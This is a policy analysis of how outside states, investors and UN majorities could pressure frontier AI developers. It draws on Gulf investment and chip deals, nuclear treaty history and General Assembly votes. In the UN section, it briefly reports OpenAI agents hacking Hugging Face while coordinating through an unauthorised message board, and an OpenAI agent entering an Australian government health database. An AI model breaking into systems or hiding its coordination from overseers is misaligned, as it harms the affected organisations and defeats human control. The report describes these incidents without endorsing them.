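MGX could have an unusual reason to want caution because it owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If one of them slowed down and lost customers to another, MGX would recover part of the loss, while a shareholder in only the slower developer would not. MGX could propose the same testing condition to all three, which might suit Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

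The idea has two weaknesses. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would be free to carry on, and MGX would lose money if they pulled ahead. MGX would also lose money if investors decided that slower progress made all AI companies less valuable. It has $20 billion of paper profit in Anthropic alone, which gives it a strong financial interest in rapid growth, and its chairman would have to believe the danger was serious before risking that profit.

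### How the United States changed G42

G42 used to work with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, and an investment fund linked to it held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American officials feared that advanced technology sold to G42 would end up in China. They could apply pressure because, since October 2023, companies have needed an American licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

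In December 2023 Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. G42's investment fund sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. The two companies gave security assurances under an agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

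Microsoft took a minority stake in G42 and put its president, Brad Smith, on the board. MGX has taken part in far larger funding rounds at American developers but is not known to have received anything similar. The difference arose mainly because Microsoft could offer G42 a route to chips it couldn't get elsewhere, while American developers have many other sources of capital. The size of the investment had little to do with it.

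The G42 case meets the test for leverage better than almost anything the Dutch achieved. G42, which is controlled by one of the UAE's most powerful officials, dropped suppliers and investments it would otherwise have kept, and its chief executive explained why. But the demand was about China and had nothing to do with how safely anyone built AI.

President Trump relaxed the American position in May 2025, when he and the UAE's president announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other advanced technology. In return, it would cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, OpenAI's joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Early reports suggested the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year,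 with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies working there.

The promised investments probably helped change American policy. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Trump presented such pledges as a success. Another reason for the change was that his advisers wanted Gulf states to buy American technology before Huawei could supply them. So this may be a case of outsiders influencing Washington with capital, but they used that influence to obtain chips.

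Washington also kept control of the chip supply. It held back licences for months while American officials pressed the UAE to complete its investments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The licences cover a fixed number of chips, so both companies will have to apply for new ones when they want more.

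MGX's investments give Washington further leverage. The firm aims to put up to 80 percent of its portfolio into American projects, according to UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*, a site that promotes US-UAE ties. These assets are subject to American law, and the US government could freeze them in a serious dispute.

### Developers' worries about Gulf investors

Anthropic's leaders were wary of Gulf money before they accepted it. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, CNBC reported that the company had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A Mubadala subsidiary bought about $500 million of the shares.

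In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators, but thought the region had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He was also worried about influence. A fund that might invest again later has some power over a company even if its shares carry no special rights, because the company will not want to offend it. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for them.

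Amodei's message is good evidence that a developer can feel pressure from an investor that has made no demand. It also suggests that Anthropic would have resisted a demand, at least one about where it built data centres or how it used its models. Anthropic might have been more receptive to a request for more testing, since it already presents itself as a careful company. The message predates most of the money Anthropic now has, and the company's leaders have less reason to worry about offending a fund than they did then.

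He objected much more strongly to large training clusters in the Gulf than to Gulf shareholders. He thought the AI supply chain was too dangerous to put in the hands of authoritarian governments, which could use it for military power or to pressure democracies.

### Does a host gain power once the chips arrive?

The Abu Dhabi campus would give the UAE much more to bargain with than any Gulf state has today. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt site, the largest outside the United States. G42 leads the project, which begins with Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion and involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

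Saudi Arabia has plans on a similar scale. Humain wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

A government with the chips on its territory can do things a shareholder can't, such as cut off their electricity, send in inspectors, refuse entry to foreign engineers or seize the equipment. It could also try to steal the weights of any model stored there. If a developer came to rely on the site for training, the host could threaten to interrupt months of work. It could also make a milder demand, such as outside testing of any model trained there, and enforce it through the contract for land and power.

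The usual reply is that the United States keeps the most important forms of control. When the campus was announced, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres. An operator can move work to another site, withdraw its models and stop supporting the software. Washington can refuse licences for replacement parts and the next generation of chips. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that diversion would also be easy to detect, because the server racks weigh about two tonnes and an inspector could count them.

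This reply is stronger for a long dispute than for a short one. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so a government that seized them could probably keep many running for a while. It would need skilled engineers and would gradually run short of parts, and the chips would be obsolete in a few years. But in the first week of a dispute, the side with access to the building and the power supply would have an advantage.

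That advantage would shrink quickly. Suppose a host has 5 percent of a developer's computing power and switches it off, and the developer was planning to double its total each year by building elsewhere. The missing machines would be 2.5 percent of the planned total after one year and 1.25 percent after two. A host would therefore have to get what it wanted soon, unlike the Dutch with their chipmaking machines.

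Switching off the data centres would also hurt the host country. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If the site mostly serves local users, a shutdown would harm them more than it would slow research in California. The threat would be stronger if developers trained their newest models in Abu Dhabi, but they and the American government can keep that work in the United States.

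Hosting data centres also fits the three conditions for leverage poorly. American developers have other sites, and the first Stargate plan alone was for 10 gigawatts in the United States. If the UAE withdrew access, they would lose a few percent of their capacity, and it could lose its supply of chips. The UAE also relies on the United States for military protection, which it has needed badly in 2026.

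### The effect of the Iran war

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. The actual site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

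Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Most expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single large campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would raise costs or delay construction. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

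The first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, were due to start operating in 2026. They had not started by 26 October but were expected to before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE therefore has little hosting capacity to bargain with at present.

The war has probably weakened the Gulf states' position as hosts for data centres. They had offered developers cheap energy and a safe place to build. Developers must now weigh the cheap energy against the risk of a missile strike. Protecting the sites will also require interceptors and other military equipment, much of which the Gulf states buy from the United States. If the UAE threatened to cut off OpenAI's electricity, it would do so while relying on American forces to help defend the power stations.

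## Nuclear precedents: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Ban Treaty

States without nuclear weapons have spent almost sixty years trying to restrain the states that have them. They have rarely had supplies or money to withhold, so they have relied mostly on treaties and votes. In 1968 they agreed to a bargain with the nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2017 many of them adopted the Ban Treaty, which prohibits the weapons. New Zealand, acting alone, closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s.

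### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV protects every member's right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not admit it.

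The treaty sets much more exact obligations for non-nuclear states than for the five nuclear-weapon states. *Text of the Treaty*, published by the UN's disarmament office, shows that the original non-nuclear members had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring it into force. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and no inspector checks whether the five nuclear-weapon states are negotiating.

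Non-nuclear states had leverage in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty because both superpowers wanted to stop them from building nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland all had the industry to do so in the 1960s. The superpowers also wanted the treaty to be permanent, but Italy, Switzerland and others refused to renounce nuclear weapons forever without guarantees of disarmament. The treaty therefore got an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide how long to extend it.

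Only a few states had this leverage, and using it was risky. A country that built a bomb might find its neighbours building one too. It could also lose an ally's protection. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea give up a weapons programme by calling their alliance into question.

### How the non-nuclear states used their vote in 1995

The vote on extending the treaty gave every member some leverage, including those that could never have built a bomb. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, many governments considered the five-yearly reviews and a periodic decision on extension their only means of making the nuclear states comply. Onderco (2021) finds in *Networked Nonproliferation* that most members at first opposed making the treaty permanent. Indonesia wanted rolling periods of 25 years, and Venezuela proposed an extension of only five years.

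The nuclear states made some concessions before the conference opened in New York in April 1995. In March, the UN's disarmament forum agreed a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. On 11 April, the Security Council adopted a resolution promising help to non-nuclear states that came under nuclear attack. These steps required little of the nuclear states, but they probably came sooner because of the approaching vote.

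A participant told Welsh (1995) that many delegations at the conference would accept a permanent treaty only as an "indefinite extension plus", meaning that they also wanted concrete commitments to disarm. South Africa, which had dismantled its own small arsenal, suggested what the "plus" might be. The resulting package made the treaty permanent, strengthened the five-yearly reviews and set out principles for disarmament, including a 1996 target for finishing a treaty banning nuclear tests (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). The Arab states made their agreement depend on action over Israel's nuclear weapons, and got what the Acronym Institute calls a watered-down resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

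The conference adopted the package without a vote because everyone could see that a vote for a permanent treaty would pass. InDepthNews' *25 years after the indefinite extension of the nuclear non proliferation treaty*, a participant's memoir, describes a briefcase of signed declarations from 111 delegations in favour of making the treaty permanent. The treaty had fewer than 180 members, so about 90 votes would have been enough.

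Historians disagree about why so many governments changed their position. American pressure was part of the reason. President Clinton sent stern messages to Egypt and Mexico, and Mexico had just received an American economic rescue package. Onderco objects that the United States could never have coerced all its opponents, and gives more weight to America's network of partners, who persuaded one another. Both accounts could be true, since a government that sees friendly governments signing has less reason to resist pressure.

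Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, later described the package as "politically binding" (Dhanapala (2000)). A government that broke its promises would be embarrassed but would not break any law. The extension, by contrast, was legally binding and permanent. The non-nuclear states had given up the chance to vote again on extending the treaty in return for promises they could not enforce. Under Indonesia's proposal, they would have had another vote in 2020, a few months after the United States and Russia abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

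Still, the vote may have given non-nuclear states less leverage than it seemed to. Most of them wanted the treaty to survive because it kept their neighbours from getting the bomb, so a threat to let it lapse was hardly believable. American officials also maintained that the treaty would stay in force if the conference reached no decision. A determined majority could perhaps have extended the treaty for another fixed term, but it would have had trouble using the next vote to force anyone to disarm.

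### What became of the pledges

The review conferences of 2000 and 2010 added longer lists of promises. In 2000 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven non-nuclear states disappointed by early meetings under the new review process, led the push for 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament (Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability*). The 2010 conference agreed on 22 disarmament actions.

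| Pledge | Year | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a test ban by 1996 | 1995 | Finished on time but never in force; the United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons | 1995, repeated later | No serious negotiations |
| Work towards a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995, repeated later | No zone; Israel stays out of the talks |
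| Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | The United States left it in 2002 |
| Reduce nuclear arsenals | All three | Large American and Russian cuts, which then stalled; their last treaty expired in February 2026 |

The test ban is the best of these results. No country except North Korea is known to have carried out a full nuclear explosion since 1998, even though the treaty isn't in force. But the five nuclear-weapon states had already gathered data from hundreds of tests, so stopping was easier for them than it would have been in 1970. Arsenals also shrank, from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1995 to about 12,000 now, but more because of the end of the Cold War and bargaining between Washington and Moscow than because of pressure from non-nuclear states.

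Some of the pledges were too vague to enforce, even through political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment, assessing the 13 steps in 2008, found that judging whether states had reduced the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies could be subjective. It also observed that some states used the inaction of others to excuse their own. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Acheson, 2015) found that states had complied far less with their 2010 promises on disarmament than with those on non-proliferation and civilian technology.

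The 2026 Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as had the previous two. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupied, and the United States blocked it in 2015 over the proposed Middle East zone. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

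The review conferences are also easy to block because they work by consensus, so any state, nuclear or not, has a veto. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry said the lack of an agreed document was no tragedy, RIA Novosti reported. Russia can take that view because the treaty still forbids other countries the bomb even when a conference fails.

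### How the Ban Treaty came about

Frustrated non-nuclear states began to look for a forum without a veto. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. Doctors and relief workers explained that no organisation could care for the survivors of even one attack on a city. This moved the discussion from military strategy, where the nuclear powers could claim superior knowledge, to medicine and disaster relief. At the last conference, in Vienna, Austria promised to work for a legal ban, and more than 120 governments eventually endorsed its pledge.

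In December 2016, the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers and nearly all American allies stayed away from the talks. On 7 July 2017, the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, ninety days after Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify it.

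The Ban Treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to let other countries station them on their territory, or to help anyone do these things. It binds only the states that join. Its supporters knew no nuclear power would join soon, but they hoped a ban would make the weapons disreputable. They thought banks might then stop financing the manufacturers, and voters in allied countries might turn against hosting American bombs. Campaigners had seen something similar with landmines, which many countries outside the 1997 ban stopped using or exporting.

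The Ban Treaty now has 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia.

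### Has the Ban Treaty changed anything?

The ban treaty's campaigners can point to some divestment. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons, and gave changes at the UN as one of its reasons. The campaign itself counted 338 financial institutions with large investments in such companies in 2021 and 260 in early 2025. But the remaining investors' holdings had grown to more than $500 billion, and manufacturers with guaranteed state contracts can do without a pension fund's money. The ban also can't explain every sale, since Norway's state fund excluded these companies years before the treaty existed.

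The United States seems to have thought the treaty could do some damage. In October 2016, it sent NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against negotiations and warning that a ban could disrupt the alliance's nuclear planning. In 2017, according to Swedish press reports, Defence Secretary James Mattis warned Sweden that signing would harm military cooperation. Sweden had voted for the text, but in 2019 it decided not to sign, and it joined NATO in 2024. In October 2020, as the treaty neared fifty ratifications, the United States wrote to countries that had ratified it, calling ratification a strategic error and asking them to withdraw. None withdrew, and Honduras ratified within days.

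American pressure therefore worked on a government that wanted American protection but not on those that didn't depend on it. The same division appears in the debates in allied countries. Australia's Labor Party committed in 2018 to joining the treaty but has governed since 2022 without signing it. Germany, Norway and Belgium sent observers to early meetings but had stopped by 2025. Akira Kawasaki's newsletter (2026) describes proposals in Japan to move in the opposite direction, loosening the country's non-nuclear principles so that American nuclear weapons could enter, in expectation of a new American cruise missile. Kawasaki, a Japanese campaigner for the ban, considers the debate itself alarming.

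The Ban Treaty has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 14,900 warheads in January 2017 and 12,200 in January 2025, but the total fell because the United States and Russia dismantled retired weapons. The number available to armed forces hardly changed, and China's arsenal more than doubled to about 600. Even the Arms Control Association, which is sympathetic to the ban, said in a statement to the treaty's first Review Conference that the ban "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear states (*Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026).

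That conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with 46 countries observing and the nuclear powers boycotting it. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that it adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The most practical decision created a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with governments and organisations offering money. The members put off setting up a trust fund. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. They also asked nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters their command systems.

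Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the meeting had already influenced two nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had widened compensation for test victims during the meeting. The timing makes some influence plausible, but veterans and islanders had campaigned for these measures for decades. Even if Parke is right, the two governments were addressing harm from past tests, and neither gave up any weapons.

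### New Zealand's port ban

New Zealand made a smaller demand of a nuclear power and put it into effect at once. French tests in the Pacific had turned much of the public against nuclear weapons, and in July 1984 the Labour Party under David Lange won an election on a promise to keep them out of the country's harbours. New Zealand was allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, and American warships visited regularly.

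In early 1985, the United States asked to send the destroyer USS Buchanan to New Zealand. The ship ran on conventional fuel but could carry nuclear depth charges. The United States would neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons on any ship, so New Zealand could not find out whether the Buchanan was carrying any. Lange's government refused the visit. In 1987 parliament turned the government's policy into law, banning nuclear-powered ships as well and requiring the prime minister to be satisfied that a visiting warship carried no nuclear weapons.

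The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand, sharply reduced intelligence sharing and, in August 1986, suspended its promise to defend the country. American officials worried more that Japan, Australia or European countries would copy New Zealand than about losing its harbours, because they needed access to those other countries much more. But they imposed no trade sanctions. New Zealand lost its place as a close ally and some military training, but this did not put it in danger because it had no hostile neighbour. A country with a hostile neighbour, such as South Korea, would have found the same punishment harder to bear.

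New Zealand kept the ban, and within a few years the main opposition party had accepted it. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships. The order removed most of the practical conflict, but Bush gave it because of the collapse of Soviet power, and there is no sign that New Zealand influenced him. Military relations recovered slowly. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first American warship to visit in more than thirty years, after the prime minister judged under the 1987 law that it was not nuclear-armed.

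The United States eventually accepted New Zealand's rule, but only after three decades and a change in world politics. The rule covered only what entered New Zealand's territory, so the government could enforce it by refusing permission to enter. It did not reduce the number of American warheads or the danger of a nuclear war that would have harmed New Zealand too. A country that refused to host data centres or to admit untested AI models could probably also hold its position, though with some losses. To stop developers from building dangerous models elsewhere, it would have to influence what happens outside its territory, which New Zealand did not try to do with its rule.

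### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI who invoke the NPT usually want to keep a dangerous technology from spreading. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for example, propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments guard nuclear material. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) because they think restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Both sides are mainly concerned with newcomers, whereas countries outside the AI race would need to restrain the leaders.

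*The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the nuclear comparison incomplete for a similar reason. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The agreement would bind superpowers and large companies as well as rogue states, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. On this view, Article VI is the only part of the NPT that resembles what outsiders want from AI developers, and it has been the least successful part.

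MIRI prefers to compare its plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Churchill's Britain and the Soviet Union. The United States and China would cooperate because they feared the same thing. MIRI concedes that critics could say the AI threat is neither clear nor external. Under this model, other countries would also have to wait for the two governments to become frightened, although they could try to speed this up with evidence, as the humanitarian conferences tried to do for nuclear weapons.

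The 1968 bargain would be hard to repeat. Pakistan and North Korea managed to build nuclear bombs while they were poor, so the superpowers had good reason to offer many countries something in return for restraint. Very few countries could train a frontier model, and most of those would need American chips. Washington would gain nothing from Peru's promise not to train one. France could make a more serious threat to do so, but carrying it out would add another competitor to the race France wanted to slow. The American government also wants other countries to buy American AI, not to abstain from AI.

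This last difference helps outsiders. Governments own nuclear weapons and fund them with taxes, so Mexico could not reduce an arsenal's funding by refusing to buy anything. AI companies sell to people and businesses in countries that might object. The Ban Treaty's 75 parties produce roughly a tenth of the world's output. If their share of AI spending were the same and they barred models that had not passed an outside test, developers would have about half as much revenue to lose as in the earlier example, where Europe supplied 20 percent. That might be enough to persuade developers to adopt a cheap safeguard, but not to accept a long delay.

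Members of such a ban would also have to give up more than members of the nuclear one. Austria gave up no weapons when it joined the Ban Treaty, but if it barred a frontier model, its hospitals and software companies would lose a tool they already used. Members also could not easily copy the NPT's separation of peaceful uses from military ones. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same AI model can help one user treat a disease and another spread it.

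Alliances would probably divide an AI coalition as they divided the nuclear one. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands supply the chemicals, memory, mirrors and machines that frontier AI depends on, and all four stayed out of the Ban Treaty while relying on American nuclear protection. If they stayed out of an AI treaty for similar reasons, its members would control almost none of the supplies that developers need, even if many countries joined.

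## Majorities in the UN General Assembly

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Countries outside the AI race can therefore outvote the United States and China if enough of them agree, much as states without nuclear weapons outvoted nuclear-armed states to start the Ban Treaty negotiations. The Assembly has passed several resolutions on AI since 2024, but it can't enforce them.

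### What a resolution can do

Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss almost any subject and recommend action to governments, but its recommendations bind nobody, including the governments that voted for them. The Assembly has more power over the UN itself. It sets the budget, divides the cost among members and creates new bodies, so a government that votes against a new committee still has to help pay for it. The United States owes the largest share, 22 percent, though it often pays late.

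The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations that powerful states oppose. In November 2024 its economic committee approved a text on international tax cooperation with 125 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. Nigeria had introduced it for the African states. Negotiations on a tax convention began a few months later, and the United States walked out of the first session.

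If another forum fails to agree on a treaty, the Assembly can adopt the text itself. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it five days later by 154 votes to three. But the treaty does not bind Russia, which never signed it, or the United States, which signed it and then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

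Only the Security Council can give orders to every member. In 2004 it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and it could in principle require them to test frontier models. But the United States and China could each veto such an order, as could Russia, Britain and France.

### The AI resolutions

The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution in March 2024 without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but much of it was about international development. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, asked members to commit to "closing the digital gap within and between nations", according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese text on helping poorer countries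 build AI skills and infrastructure, again without a vote. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions and gave up little by doing so. Neither text covered military AI or set a requirement that a developer could violate.

In September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and the Assembly settled the terms for both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarise the research each year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Its co-chairs summarise the discussions, and governments do not negotiate a text. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue deals with military AI.

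The United States accepted these terms without asking for a vote but objected when the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate said that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The panel they approved could not make recommendations to the United States.

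The majority split in the next contested vote. In late November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft covered civilian AI in development and support for the panel and the Dialogue. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions began. Britain, Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

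The draft passed because abstentions don't count, but only 41 percent of UN members voted for it. Its opponents included many of the countries with the most leverage over AI developers, such as Japan, the Netherlands and the rest of the European market. A majority without them can still create committees, but it has much less to withhold if a developer ignores it.

### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

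The panel's most relevant work on frontier AI is a brief it published as the Assembly opened its session in September 2026. The brief covered the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July and described how they coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

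A brief like this may be useful to governments that have no institute of their own to test models. It gives Peru and Kenya an account of the accident that comes from neither the company nor Washington. It might also persuade a developer state to be more careful. But unlike the European Commission, the panel can't compel a company to hand over records, so it depends on what developers publish or volunteer. The American government has also rejected the panel's authority in advance.

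The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. It has produced no commitments, and its terms do not provide for any.

### Frontier AI in New York, September 2026

The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The speeches did not commit any government to action, but they show that governments had noticed the subject.

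On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to expertise that can be used as a weapon in cyberspace, biology and chemistry. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

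Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position as the opposite of the American one. The meeting was a briefing, where the Council hears speakers and normally makes no decisions. Even with China's support, France could not have overcome an American veto.

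The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The United States was therefore willing to discuss at least one safety problem with its main rival, but not to let the UN govern it.

### The votes on autonomous weapons

Resolutions on autonomous weapons are a better test of whether a majority can put pressure on a powerful state than those on civilian AI, which are too recent and too mild. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets using sensor data, without a human choosing each target. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for 13 years, and the Assembly has voted on them every year since 2023. Austria leads the resolutions. They go first to the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

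*164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, by Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, gives the result of the first committee vote. The alliance has also published the results of the later votes. The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The last four columns cover the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China | Israel |
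|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |

In the autumn of 2026 the committee approved the latest resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has barely changed in four years because it was near its maximum from the start. The most important change followed a US election. The United States voted for the first two resolutions under President Biden and against the third under President Trump.

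India went the other way. It voted against the first resolution and was one of fifteen states that abstained on the second, as the University of Padua Human Rights Centre lists them. In 2025 it was among neither the opponents nor the abstainers, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet in September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on such policies, named India among the key opponents of treaty negotiations, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). A government gives up nothing by softening its General Assembly vote if it can still block a treaty in Geneva.

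The resolutions asked for little, and the Assembly has never told any state to stop building a weapon. The second resolution created a new UN forum for discussion (Human Rights Watch, 2024), which brought in states that take no part in the Geneva talks. In 2025 the Assembly asked the negotiators in Geneva to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

### What happened in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to draft elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held this view, according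 to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 all 128 parties agreed on a text that defined autonomous weapons. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

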